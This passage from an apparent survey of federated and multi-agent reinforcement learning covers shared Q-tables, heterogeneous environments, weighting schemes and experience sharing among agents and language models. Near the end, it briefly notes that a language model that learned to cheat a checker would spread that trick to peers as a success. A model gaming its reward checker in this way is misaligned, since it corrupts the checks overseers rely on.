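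Whether differences in behaviour help can depend on the averaging weights. Suppose 20 agents all spend 0.1% of their steps at the rarest pair, and one then starts spending 10% of its steps there. This raises the average share to about 0.6%. If this is still the rarest pair, the bound for importance averaging falls to about a sixth of its previous value. But $C_{\text{het}}$ rises from 1 to about 17, so the bound for equal averaging becomes almost three times as large. Both are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

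### Why one visitor may not be enough

If only one agent visits a pair, no other agent can check its estimate. Importance averaging makes the federation especially dependent on that agent, because its estimate gets almost all the weight for that pair.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, study federated Q-learning in which faulty agents may send the server any values. No method can estimate a state-action pair if every agent that visits it is faulty, so Maity and Mitra require that fewer than half of the agents visiting each pair are faulty. Their guarantee also requires a minimum number of agents to visit each pair, and this minimum grows slowly with the size of the problem. For 100 pairs, a million samples per agent and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 49 agents to visit every pair, including the rarest.

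Under these conditions, the server can discard the most extreme reports for each pair before averaging the rest. The faulty agents then cause an error at most on the order of $f/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring other factors, where $f$ is the fraction of agents that are faulty and $T$ is the number of samples per agent. Maity and Mitra also proved that no method can avoid an error of this order. The error shrinks with more data because the sound agents' reports move closer together, so a faulty report must be closer to them to avoid being discarded. In the ten hospitals' plain average, by contrast, the faulty analyser's effect stayed at 1 g/L however many patients the hospitals measured.

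### Learning from logs that nobody can extend

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past decisions, for example when trying out doses on patients would be dangerous. Overestimates are harder to correct in this setting because the agent can't try an action it overrates and see the result. Q-learning also takes the highest estimated value among the next actions, so a lucky result for a rarely seen action raises the estimates for all the states that lead to it.

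The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer records. *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Woo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) develops a federated version called FedLCB-Q (LCB stands for "lower confidence bound"). The agents send the server their Q-tables and visit counts, but not their records. The server averages the tables and then subtracts a penalty based on the total number of visits by all agents.

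Suppose the penalty for an action with $N$ records is $10/\sqrt{N}$. One agent's log contains 400 uses of action A with an average reward of 7, and four uses of action B with an average of 9. After the penalty, A is worth 6.5 and B only 4, so the agent chooses A. If another agent has logged B 396 times with an average reward of 8, the combined average for B is 8.01 and its penalty falls to 0.5. B is now worth about 7.5, so the shared policy chooses it. If the penalty were still based on the first agent's four records, that agent would still choose A.

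When the server first averages an entry in FedLCB-Q, each agent's value is the plain mean of its own observations, weighted by its share of the visits. Before the penalty, the result is therefore the mean of all agents' observations. In later rounds, agents without recent visits keep part of their weight. The earlier importance weights, by contrast, count only visits since the last averaging, so an agent with a recent burst of visits could override what the others had learned.

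With pessimism, the logs together need to cover only the best policy's path, not every pair. This is because the penalised estimate for the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The learned policy takes the actions with the highest penalised estimates. Actions with few records usually score low, so not knowing their true value rarely matters. Along the best policy's path, many records keep the penalties small and the estimates close to the truth. The learned policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most roughly the penalties along that path.

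No single agent needs to have recorded the whole path. One delivery firm's logs may cover the first half of the best route and another's the second half, though neither firm has driven the full route. The value of the second half then reaches the first half through the Q-values of the states where the two halves meet.

To measure this coverage, let $d^*(s,a)$ be the probability that the best policy is at a pair at a given step, and $\bar d(s,a)$ the average of the same probability over the agents' logs. With $S$ states, the coefficient $C^*_{\text{avg}}$ is the smallest number for which

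$$\frac{\min\{d^*(s,a),\, 1/S\}}{\bar d(s,a)} \le C^*_{\text{avg}}$$

at every step and every pair. It is infinite if the best policy needs a pair that nobody has logged. For tasks of $H$ steps and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the number of samples that suffices for each agent is on the order of

$$\frac{H^7 S\, C^*_{\text{avg}}}{K \varepsilon^2},$$

again without logarithmic factors. This is another linear speedup. Even with all the records in one place, any method needs on the order of $H^4 S\, C^*_{\text{avg}}/(K\varepsilon^2)$ in the worst case. The two formulas differ by a factor of $H^3$, which is 1,000 for a task of ten steps, and it isn't clear how much of that is a real cost of keeping the records apart. Communication is cheap, since about $H$ rounds of averaging are enough if the intervals between them grow gradually.

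### Good coverage without a good policy

These guarantees apply to agents that store their estimates in tables. Agents that use neural networks can do badly even when their combined data has good coverage. In *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Rengarajan, Ragothaman and colleagues (2023) gave ten agents 5,000 records each from a simulated one-legged robot. Five agents had records of a fully trained policy, and five had records of a partly trained one that performed a third as well. The robot and the rewards were the same for all ten.

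Agents that trained alone performed poorly and inconsistently, probably because 5,000 records were too few. Federated averaging did even worse. Training a single model on all 50,000 records also gave a poor policy, although half the records showed expert behaviour. If the agents had used a table, the records of weak actions would mainly have made the estimates for those actions more precise. Here, the training method also rewarded the policy for staying close to the actions in the log, so the weak records served as examples to imitate. A network has no separate entry for each state-action pair, so the server can't give an agent more weight only for the pairs it has more experience with.

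The team's own method, FEDORA, gives more weight to agents whose policies have higher estimated value, and it did better than training on the combined records. But its performance still fell markedly when Qiao and Yue (2026), in *FORLER*, added low-quality data to a setup with two agents that each had 20,000 fairly good records of a simulated walking robot. They call this effect policy pollution.

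### Agents with different goals explore for one another

So far, we have assumed that the agents' coverage differs. An agent that is still learning has to get its coverage by exploring, which can be expensive or dangerous. A greedy agent, which always takes the action that currently looks best, may never discover a better one.

Different goals can solve this problem. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that very simple exploration, such as occasionally taking a random action, can be efficient if training covers a sufficiently diverse set of tasks. Such exploration is generally inefficient on a single task.

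Woo, Joshi and Chi (2026), in *Exploration via Exploitation*, extend this idea to federated agents that don't explore on purpose. Their agents have identical transitions but different rewards, like vehicles that drive through the same city to different destinations. Each vehicle learns about the streets on its way, and the others can use that knowledge. The server only counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. From these counts it builds a shared model of the transitions, and each agent uses the model to plan for its own reward, which it knows from the start.

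One of their two algorithms, PF-UCBVI, adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions, so that agents explore deliberately. Regret is the total reward that an agent loses compared with always following its own best policy. PF-UCBVI guarantees that after $T$ episodes, the average regret per agent is at most on the order of $\sqrt{SAH^3T/K}$ plus smaller terms, where $A$ is the number of actions. The bound holds however different the agents' goals are.

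The other algorithm, PF-EFVI, is purely greedy and needs the goals to be diverse. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the probability that agent $k$ visits a pair at a given step when it acts greedily. For every pair that the agents can reach, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k(s,a) \ge \lambda_{\min} > 0.$$

This has to hold at every step and for every transition model the agents might believe in, including badly wrong ones. Otherwise an early mistake in the model could keep all the agents away from the place where they would discover it.

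The paper describes two cases where the condition can hold. In one, the agents have such strong preferences for different actions that errors in the model don't change what they do. In the other, their interests are opposed. For example, suppose two vehicles want to reach different destinations, each on its own road. If the map swaps the roads, each vehicle takes the wrong one, but together they still drive on both, so the counts will correct the map.

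If the condition holds, the leading term of the total regret is on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 \log T}{K \lambda_{\min}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\Delta_k},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the smallest difference in value between agent $k$'s best action and a worse one in any state. The regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. If $\lambda_{\min}$ and the differences stay the same, adding agents does not increase this total, so each agent's share falls in proportion to $K$. More agents with the same goal don't help to meet the condition, because they all make the same greedy choices.

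Woo and colleagues tested both algorithms in small random environments with ten states, four actions and five steps per episode. Each agent got a reward for only three of the 200 combinations of step, state and action. They also tested Fed-UCBVI, an earlier method that explores deliberately but learns one policy for all agents. The table gives the average regret per agent after 1,500 episodes.

| Agents | Own policies, exploration bonus | Own policies, greedy | One policy for all |
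|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8 | 205.4 | 107.0 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 744.9 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 1,162.7 |

A greedy agent did badly alone, but 16 of them did about as well as agents that explored on purpose. In separate runs with 128 agents, the greedy ones did better than those that explored on purpose. Measured coverage matched the theory, with one or four agents leaving some pairs unvisited and 16 or more visiting them all. But four greedy agents still lost far less than one did, so agents can benefit well before they meet the formal condition. In a comparison with 64 agents, those with different rewards spread almost evenly over the states, while those with identical rewards crowded into a few.

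The last column gives the results when agents with different goals have to share a policy as well as their knowledge of the environment. With 16 agents, each lost about 150 times as much as it did with its own policy.

The comparison between greedy and deliberate exploration is less certain. The smallest exploration bonus the researchers tried worked best, so an even smaller one might have done better and reduced the greedy agents' advantage in large groups. The environments were also tiny, and a real city has far more places that no vehicle has a reason to visit.

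The guarantees for federated Q-learning, FedLCB-Q and reward diversity all assume that agents see the full state and, most importantly, that they have identical transitions. The first two also need identical rewards. Identical transitions matter most because an agent has no data of its own on the gaps that others fill. For example, an agent on a wet floor will accept the high value that agents on dry floors learned for a fast turn until it tries one itself.

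## What happens when the agents' environments differ?

Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose between two doors. The safe door gives a reward of 0.6 in both agents' worlds. The risky door gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in A's world but only 0.1 in B's, and otherwise gives nothing. If the agents pool their experience in equal parts, the risky door seems to give 0.5 on average, so the shared policy takes the safe door. B would have chosen that door anyway, but A's average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

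More experience wouldn't help A, because 0.5 is already the correct value for a door that pays half the time, but neither agent has such a door. Whether this does any harm depends on what the safe door pays. If it paid 0.4, the shared policy would be to take the risky door, and B rather than A would lose 0.3. If it paid only 0.05, the risky door would be better for both agents, so the shared policy would suit them both even though their environments differed as much as before.

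Sharing a policy can also make both agents worse off. Suppose the left door always gives a reward of 1 in A's environment and 0 in B's, the right door does the opposite, and a third door gives 0.6 in both. The left and right doors each average 0.5 across the two environments, so the shared policy chooses the third door, and each agent gets 0.4 less than it would from its own best door.

### The average environment

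In longer tasks, an action also affects which state comes next. Let $P_k(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ takes agent $k$ to state $s'$. With $K$ agents, the average environment has the transition probabilities

$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P_1(s' \mid s,a) + \dots + P_K(s' \mid s,a)}{K}.$$

*On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) analyses agents that have the same rewards but different transitions. The agents try to learn the Q-table of the best policy in the average environment.

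If the agents average after every step, the Q-learning update leads to this goal by itself. All agents then start each step from the same table $Q$. Write $V(s')$ for the highest Q-value in state $s'$. In expectation, agent $k$ moves its entry for $(s,a)$ towards $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_k(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$, and the mean of these targets over all agents is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

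A single agent that lived in the average environment would have exactly the same target.

With neural networks the correspondence is looser, and the average may favour some agents over others. Pang, Ni and Zhong (2025) argue in *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity* that this can happen when agents' inputs vary on different scales, because the agents then learn weights of different sizes.

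### What several local steps change

Now suppose there are only two states and one action, with a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Half of the agents always stay in their current state, and the other half always switch. In the average environment, the next state is equally likely to be either one. After two steps, every agent is back in its starting state, but an agent in the average environment would be in either state with equal probability. Agents that take several local steps learn these multi-step patterns from their own environments, and the average of those patterns differs from the pattern in the average environment.

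At $\gamma = 0.9$, the two states are worth 5.5 and 4.5 in the average environment. They are worth 10 and 0 to agents that stay, and about 5.3 and 4.7 to agents that switch. If the agents average their tables only after they finish training, the shared table contains 7.6 and 2.4. Each entry is off by 2.1 from its value in the average environment, and this error is the heterogeneity bias.

However, 7.6 and 2.4 are also the true average values of the two states for these agents. The average environment misrepresents these agents. In the results of Wang and colleagues, "error" is the distance from the optimal values of this imaginary environment, so a small error does not mean that the table is accurate for any agent, or even for the average one.

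To measure heterogeneity, Wang and colleagues use the largest difference between an agent's transition probabilities and the average ones:

$$\kappa = \max_{k,s,a,s'} \left| P_k(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a) \right|$$

In the first example, the risky door leads to a win with probability 0.9 or 0.1 and the average is 0.5, so $\kappa = 0.4$. To keep coverage out of the analysis, each agent observes one random outcome of every action in every state at each step. Let $\alpha$ be the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps and $E$ the number of steps per averaging round. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the largest error in the shared table is, with high probability and without constants and logarithmic factors, at most

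$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left( e^{-\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\alpha T}} + \gamma^2\alpha(E-1)\kappa + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{K}} \right).$$

The first term is what remains of the initial error. The second comes from drift during local steps, and it vanishes if the agents average after every step ($E = 1$), no matter how much their environments differ. The third is sampling noise, the only term that shrinks when more agents join.

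This limits the linear speedup. With ten times as many agents, $\alpha$ can be ten times as large for the same noise, so the agents need about a tenth of the steps. But a larger $\alpha$ also increases the drift. If the agents want an error below $\varepsilon$, the speedup lasts as long as $K(E-1)$ stays below a threshold of the order

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Below the threshold, each agent needs on the order of $1/(K(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ steps, as it would if all environments were identical. Above it, each agent needs on the order of $\kappa E/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon)$ steps, which rises with the number of local steps and doesn't fall with the number of agents. If the threshold were 1,000, 20 agents could take 51 local steps per round, but 200 agents could take only six.

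Wang and colleagues also proved that the slowdown is real and not just a weakness of their upper bound. In the example with agents that stay or switch, for any constant learning rate up to $1/(1+\gamma)$ and at least two local steps, the error after a sufficiently long run is at least of the order

$$\frac{E}{(1-\gamma)T}.$$

A small learning rate leaves too much of the initial error, and a large one causes too much drift. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to $E$.

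The example has no sampling noise because every transition is deterministic. With noise, the drift part of the upper bound falls like $E/T$ if the agents choose $\alpha$ to suit the length of the run, while the noise part falls only like $1/\sqrt{KT}$. The noise part is therefore larger in a long run, so with everything else fixed, the number of local steps $E$ can grow roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ without making the order of the error worse.

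### An error that falls and then rises

Wang and colleagues trained 20 agents, each in its own random 25-cell maze, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper reports $\kappa = 1.2$ for these mazes. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so $\kappa$ must have been calculated another way here, perhaps as the sum of the differences.

With constant learning rates between 0.05 and 0.9, the error fell quickly from near 100, rose again and then settled. More local steps led to a larger final error. In identical mazes, the error did not rebound, and the number of local steps hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues suspect that the initial error dominates the first phase and drift dominates the second.

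A much smaller learning rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, about 0.007, avoided the rebound, but the error was still about 24 after 20,000 steps. Using a rate of 0.05 for the first 5,550 steps and the smaller rate after that gave the best result, an error of 2.75. In practice, agents can't observe the error because they don't know the correct values, and the paper leaves open how they could tell when to switch.

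### When the best shared policy has to be random

The best policy for the average environment can also perform poorly on average across the agents' own environments. The average environment behaves as if an agent switched to a randomly chosen agent's environment before every step, but each real agent stays in its own environment.

*On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example, restated here in terms of doors. Two agents each start in a room with a left and a right door. One door leads to a place that gives a reward of 10 at every later step, and the other leads back into the room. The door to the reward is on the left for agent A and on the right for agent B. The discount factor is 0.9.

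If the shared policy always takes the left door, A earns $10 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 90$ and B earns nothing, an average of 45. If it chooses a door at random with equal probability at every attempt, both agents soon get through, and each earns about 82 on average, though a cruder bound of 54 is enough for the proof. A policy with memory of past attempts does better still by taking the left door first and then the right one, which earns A 90 and B 81.

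A single agent that sees the full state of its environment always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. The shared policy doesn't have this guarantee because the state doesn't show which agent's environment it is acting in. The environment is therefore only partially observed, and a failed attempt at one door provides information about it that the current state does not.

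Federated Q-learning ends with one fixed action per state, so it can't earn more than 45 here. Its own estimates would not reveal the problem, because either door works half the time in the average environment, so "always left" seems to be worth 82 as well.

The problem arises only when the agents' transitions differ. Labbi and colleagues show that if the agents differ only in their rewards, the shared task is equivalent to a single environment whose rewards are the average of the agents' rewards, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

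Policy gradient methods can learn random policies because they store a probability for each action and adjust these probabilities directly to increase the expected total reward. Labbi and colleagues compared two federated versions of these methods with federated Q-learning on two small test problems, and both versions learned better policies than federated Q-learning did. They had built the problems so that some agents needed the opposite action from others, so the results confirm the theory but can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are.

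### "No bias" compared with what?

When agents' environments differ, some theoretical papers report a bias that never disappears, and others report none. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers compare the shared solution with different things.

Zhang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of On-Policy Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with each agent's own optimum. Their method, FedSARSA, is based on SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the next action the agent really takes instead of the best one. The agents estimate Q-values as weighted sums of features and periodically average the weights. Let $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest differences between any two agents' transitions and rewards. If the learning rate falls over time, the expected squared distance between the shared weights and agent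 $k$'s own optimal weights is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{KT} + (\varepsilon_p + \varepsilon_r)^2,$$

where factors that depend on $\gamma$ and the problem are left out. The first term has the full linear speedup. The second stays however long the agents train, and Zhang and colleagues call it generally unavoidable, since one set of weights can't equal several different optima. They suggest that agents use the shared solution as a starting point and then train on their own data, a simple form of personalization.

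Their simulations agreed with this analysis but used $\gamma = 0.2$, at which a reward three steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. In tasks with a longer horizon, differences between environments can add up over more steps.

Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2024), in *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the shared policy with the best common policy, the one with the highest average return over all agents. Their method, Fast-FedPG, corrects the drift during local steps. Let $J_k(\theta)$ be agent $k$'s expected total loss under policy parameters $\theta$ (rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better) and $J$ the average over the agents. At the start of a round, the server sends out the shared parameters $\bar\theta$ and the average gradient $\nabla J(\bar\theta)$. Each local step is then

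$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left( \nabla J_k(\theta) - \nabla J_k(\bar\theta) + \nabla J(\bar\theta) \right).$$

The agent follows the common direction, and uses its own gradient only to adjust for how far it has moved since the round began.

The two agents from the first section have losses $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}(w-1)^2$. With many uncorrected local steps, their shared parameter settled at 0.5 instead of the common optimum, 0.75. At 0.75, their gradients are +0.75 and −0.75, so the average gradient is zero. Under the corrected rule, each agent subtracts its own starting gradient and doesn't move. The shared parameter can therefore stay at 0.75 however many local steps the agents take.

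Zhu and colleagues proved that Fast-FedPG reaches the best common policy with a linear speedup and no heterogeneity bias. But this wouldn't help agent A, because the best common policy in the door example is to choose the safe door. Fast-FedPG would learn that policy without bias, and A would still lose 0.3 each time.

The guarantee also requires identical transitions, so the agents may differ only in their rewards. It assumes that any policy with a small gradient is close to optimal. When transitions differ, Zhu and colleagues guarantee only that the gradient approaches zero, which can happen at a poor policy. Labbi and colleagues found that averaging can break this kind of link between a small gradient and a near-optimal policy, even when it holds for every agent's own objective. Their own guarantee for different transitions uses another benchmark, the average of what the agents could earn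 if each had its own best policy, and leaves a gap that grows as the environments become more different.

| Analysis | Agents differ in | Yardstick | Bound on the error after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Q-learning, Wang and colleagues | Transitions | Optimum of the average environment | None, if the learning rate shrinks suitably |
| FedSARSA, Zhang and colleagues | Transitions and rewards | Each agent's own optimum | Grows with the differences |
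| Fast-FedPG, Zhu and colleagues | Rewards | Best common policy | None |
| Policy gradient, Labbi and colleagues | Transitions and rewards | Average of the agents' own best returns | Grows with the differences |

### Easy and hard environments

So far every agent has had the same weight. An alternative is to give more weight to agents whose policies earn higher returns, as FEDORA does in the previous section. This makes sense when agents have data of different quality from the same environment, but when their environments differ, a high return may only mean that an agent has an easy task.

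Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Easy Clients*, tested this with eight simulated robots that had to reach a goal in a square arena five metres wide without hitting anything. Four trained in empty arenas, two among 20 pillars whose random positions changed with every attempt, and two among 25 pillars in a fixed grid. With plain federated averaging, the robots in empty arenas had little left to learn after about 30 of the 60 rounds, while the others were still improving. Weighting the robots by return gives the most influence to those in empty arenas, which have the least left to learn.

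Their method, FedDIA, weights agents by improvement and difficulty instead. Each agent measures its average return with the shared model before local training, $r_k^{\text{pre}}$, and with its own updated model afterwards, $r_k^{\text{post}}$. The server calculates the improvement $r_k^{\text{post}} - r_k^{\text{pre}}$, counts negative values as zero, and rescales the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This gives $I_k$. The difficulty $D_k$ is 1 for the agent with the lowest return before training, 0 for the one with the highest, and in proportion for those in between. With the settings from the main experiments, the weights are

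$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left(I_k(1 + D_k)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(I_j(1 + D_j)\right)}.$$

An agent that hasn't improved gets no bonus for difficulty. If no agent has improved, they all get equal weight.

Suppose three robots raise their returns from 200 to 202, from 120 to 140 and from 40 to 60. Weights proportional to the final returns would be 50%, 35% and 15%. FedDIA rescales the improvements to 0, 1 and 1 and the difficulties to 0, 0.5 and 1, so its weights are 8%, 35% and 57%.

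Tun and colleagues tested the final models in the three training layouts and two new ones. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three training runs. The last column is for models trained while one of the two robots in the grid was defective and took random actions.

| Method | Empty | Random pillars | Grid | Mean of all five layouts | Mean with a defective robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
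| Federated averaging | 99.2 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 68.7 | 55.0 |
| Weighting by return | 99.9 | 64.1 | 35.9 | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| FedDIA | 98.5 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 75.6 |

In the main test, FedDIA beat federated averaging, the best of the five alternatives, by 6.8 points, mostly because of the layouts with many pillars. Weighting by return did worse than equal weights, especially in the grid. FedDIA effectively replaces the average environment with one weighted more toward hard arenas, and it was slightly less successful than the other two methods in the empty arena.

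A robot that trained alone among random pillars succeeded in 68.8% of attempts, about as often as the federated averaging model built from eight robots, four of which trained in empty rooms. Varied experience evidently helped as much as pooling with seven other robots. But the standalone robot did worse with unfamiliar shapes. In a simulated living room with furniture, it succeeded in 37.1% of attempts, compared with 61.3% for federated averaging and 74.8% for FedDIA.

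It is less clear which part of the weighting rule matters. In a smaller test with four robots, weighting by improvement alone gave a success rate of 29.6%, difficulty alone 30.6% and the standard combination 36.4%. A slightly stronger difficulty bonus lowered the success rate to 22.4%. Results also varied a lot between runs, so this test can't separate the effects of improvement and difficulty.

The defective robot lowered the score of federated averaging by almost 14 points but had almost no effect on FedDIA. A robot that moves at random learns nothing useful, so its measured improvement should stay low. Weighting by return also gives such a robot little influence. Surprisingly, that method scored 9 points higher with the defective robot than without it, which is another reason to be cautious about averages of three runs.

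A consistent fault could be harder for FedDIA to handle. Suppose one robot always pulls left. The shared policy would work badly for it, and local training would improve its return by teaching it to steer right. FedDIA would then give this robot a high weight because its return improved greatly in what looks like a difficult environment, but its correction would send robots without the fault off course. Tun and colleagues did not test this kind of fault.

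## Does sharing experience help agents that act in the same world?

The robots in the last section trained in separate arenas. In a shared arena, each robot would be part of the others' environment. A robot might learn to pass on the left because the others keep to the right, and that habit would fail if the others stopped doing so.

In an early study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) compared what agents acting in the same world can share. Simulated hunters used Q-learning to catch randomly moving prey on a grid, and each hunter saw only prey within a certain distance. They could share their current observations, their experience (records of successful hunts) or their learned policies.

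A hunter that received a scout's observations eventually caught prey in fewer steps than one that didn't, and the advantage grew with the scout's range of vision. But when two very short-sighted hunters scouted for each other, training got worse, because the one near the prey lost sight of it before the other could learn to catch up.

Sharing records of past hunts or sharing policies, by contrast, made the hunters learn faster, but they reached the same final performance as hunters that learned alone. A partner's records can replace hunts that an agent hasn't had time for, but they don't show the agent where the prey is now.

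Tan also tried a task in which two hunters had to corner prey together. Hunters that couldn't see each other often chased different prey. Those that could see each other learned more slowly at first, because tracking a partner's position multiplies the number of states to learn about, but they eventually performed much better. They improved further when they also shared observations.

### Learning from another agent's actions

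Records of joint hunts can go out of date. Suppose an approach from the left succeeds only if the partner comes from the right. If the partner used to come from the right 90% of the time but now does so only 10% of the time, an agent learning from the old records would estimate a value of 0.9 for an action that is now worth 0.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which each record is stored with a "fingerprint", such as the training iteration, so that the learner can account for when it was made.

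Another agent's records also reflect that agent's preferences. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this in a method called SEAC. Each agent has a policy $\pi_i$ and an estimate $V_i(o)$ of the discounted reward it can expect after observing $o$. After an action $a$, it calculates how much better things went than expected,

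$$\delta = r + \gamma V_i(o') - V_i(o),$$

and makes the action more likely if $\delta$ is positive. When the record comes from agent $k$, agent $i$ multiplies the update by the importance ratio

$$\frac{\pi_i(a \mid o)}{\pi_k(a \mid o)}.$$

Suppose that in a given situation agent $k$ turns left 80% of the time and agent $i$ 20% of the time. Of 100 records from agent $k$, 80 are left turns, each weighted by 0.25, and 20 are right turns, each weighted by 4. The weighted totals are 20 and 80, the proportions agent $i$ would have produced.

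The ratio doesn't correct for which situations agent $k$ gets into, and much of the benefit of sharing probably comes from agent $k$ reaching situations that are new to agent $i$. In a familiar situation, the corrected records are on average more of what agent $i$ already has. But if agent $i$ has never come near the goal, agent $k$'s records may be the only ones it has of the last few steps.

The results fit this explanation. Christianos and colleagues used tasks with rare rewards, where exploration is difficult. In the easiest version of a food-collecting game, sharing made no significant difference. In the hardest of four simulated warehouse tasks, SEAC's final returns were about 70% higher than those of independent agents. SEAC's returns were also about 160% higher than those of agents that trained one common policy on all agents' records, so the gain wasn't simply due to more data. Sharing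 failed in a simulated battle, where the SEAC agents learned to run away instead of to win.

### Which records are worth sharing?

Agents in SEAC share all their experience, but agents that use Q-learning can be more selective, because they usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past records from which they repeatedly draw training examples. They also don't need the importance ratio, because the Q-learning target uses the best next action, whatever the other agent did next.

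Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose which records agents share based on surprise, the size of the gap between the Q-learning target and the current estimate. In the main version of their method, SUPER, an agent sends a record to all the others if its surprise is in, for example, the top 10% of the last 1,500 records. In Pursuit, a game where several agents have to surround a target, this raised the total reward from 181.4 to 454.5. Sharing between about 1% and 10% of records worked best. Sharing everything ended with a slightly lower reward than sharing nothing, and sharing a small random selection gave no significant improvement.

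The amount shared matters, probably because it determines how much of each agent's buffer comes from the others. If ten agents share everything, that fraction is nine tenths. If each shares 10% of its records, an agent receives 0.9 records for every one it collects, so slightly more than half of its buffer is still its own.

SEAC did worse than independent Q-learners in Pursuit and needed about ten times as many steps to match them. But the two methods use different learning algorithms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

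An older experiment found that selecting by surprise can backfire. Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained pairs of agents to balance a pole on a cart. Each agent had its own cart, so the two could not interfere with each other. The last two rows of the table are for agents that also used surprise to select experiences from their own buffers.

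| What the partner sent | Episodes needed alone | Episodes needed with sharing | Failed runs with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 318 | 318 | 0 of 100 |
| Records from the receiver's unexplored regions | 318 | 154 | 0 of 100 |
| Surprising records | 300 | 460 | 26 of 100 |
| Surprising records from unexplored regions | 300 | 207 | 5 of 100 |

The second method reduced the number of episodes by 51.4%. Before each exchange, an agent listed the regions of the state space where it had ten or fewer records, and its partner sent only records from those regions.

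Souza and colleagues suspect that surprise failed because a constant stream of top-priority records kept the agents from replaying their older ones. The number of shared records may have made this worse, since an agent could receive 128 after every episode but would add only 20 of its own if its pole fell after 20 steps.

Surprise also measures what was new to the sender. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it a reasonable guide when the agents are alike but don't expect it to work when they are very different. The list of unexplored regions is based on what the receiver lacks, but both agents must describe states the same way.

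More partners helped only up to a point. With records from unexplored regions, the median number of episodes was 254 for one agent, 111 for two, 99 for four and 123 for ten. Sharing one store of records can also make extra learners less useful. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (2026) points out that when many learners favor the more surprising records in a shared store, they keep drawing the same few. Adding learners then increases the number of draws much faster than the number of different records they learn from.

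### Language models that share their attempts

Recent experiments with language models also support limited sharing. In them, one model's answer doesn't change whether another's is correct, so they provide evidence about what to share but not about how agents interfere with each other.

Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, trained eight copies of a small language model on puzzles whose answers a program could check. In each round, each model trained on eight questions with eight attempted answers per question, some its own and the rest from the other models.

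| Own questions | Questions from others | Total reward over training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

Models trained on an even mix of their own and others' questions earned 94% more reward than models that shared nothing. With six questions from others, performance rose and fell sharply during training. Amico and colleagues suggest that weaker models' answers hindered the stronger models, and that the shared pool got worse because each model contributed too little.

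Part of the 94% may not be due to other models. If all eight answers to a question get the same score, the training method has no basis for favoring any of them. The models discarded such questions when they drew from the pool, but a model without sharing had to keep any among its own. The experiment did not include a standalone model that could generate extra questions and filter them the same way.

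Importance ratios are harder to use with text because the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for each word choice. If one model is 5% more likely than another to choose each of 100 words, the ratio for the whole text is about 131, so a few texts can dominate the training. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for different kinds of models to learn from each other. A model could train on all of its peers' attempts, use only the peers' scores to judge its own attempts, or receive a peer's solution only when it had failed at a problem and the peer's answer had passed the check.

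The last option gave the best balance between stable training and access to new solutions. Like the list of unexplored regions, it helps the receiver where it has a gap. But it depends on a reliable check, because a model that learned to cheat the checker would pass on the trick as a success.

### When shared observations make a problem tractable

Tan's hunters did better when they shared what they saw, but they still had to find a good joint policy. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, studied when agents can find one in a reasonable amount of time. Their main results concern equilibria, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy.

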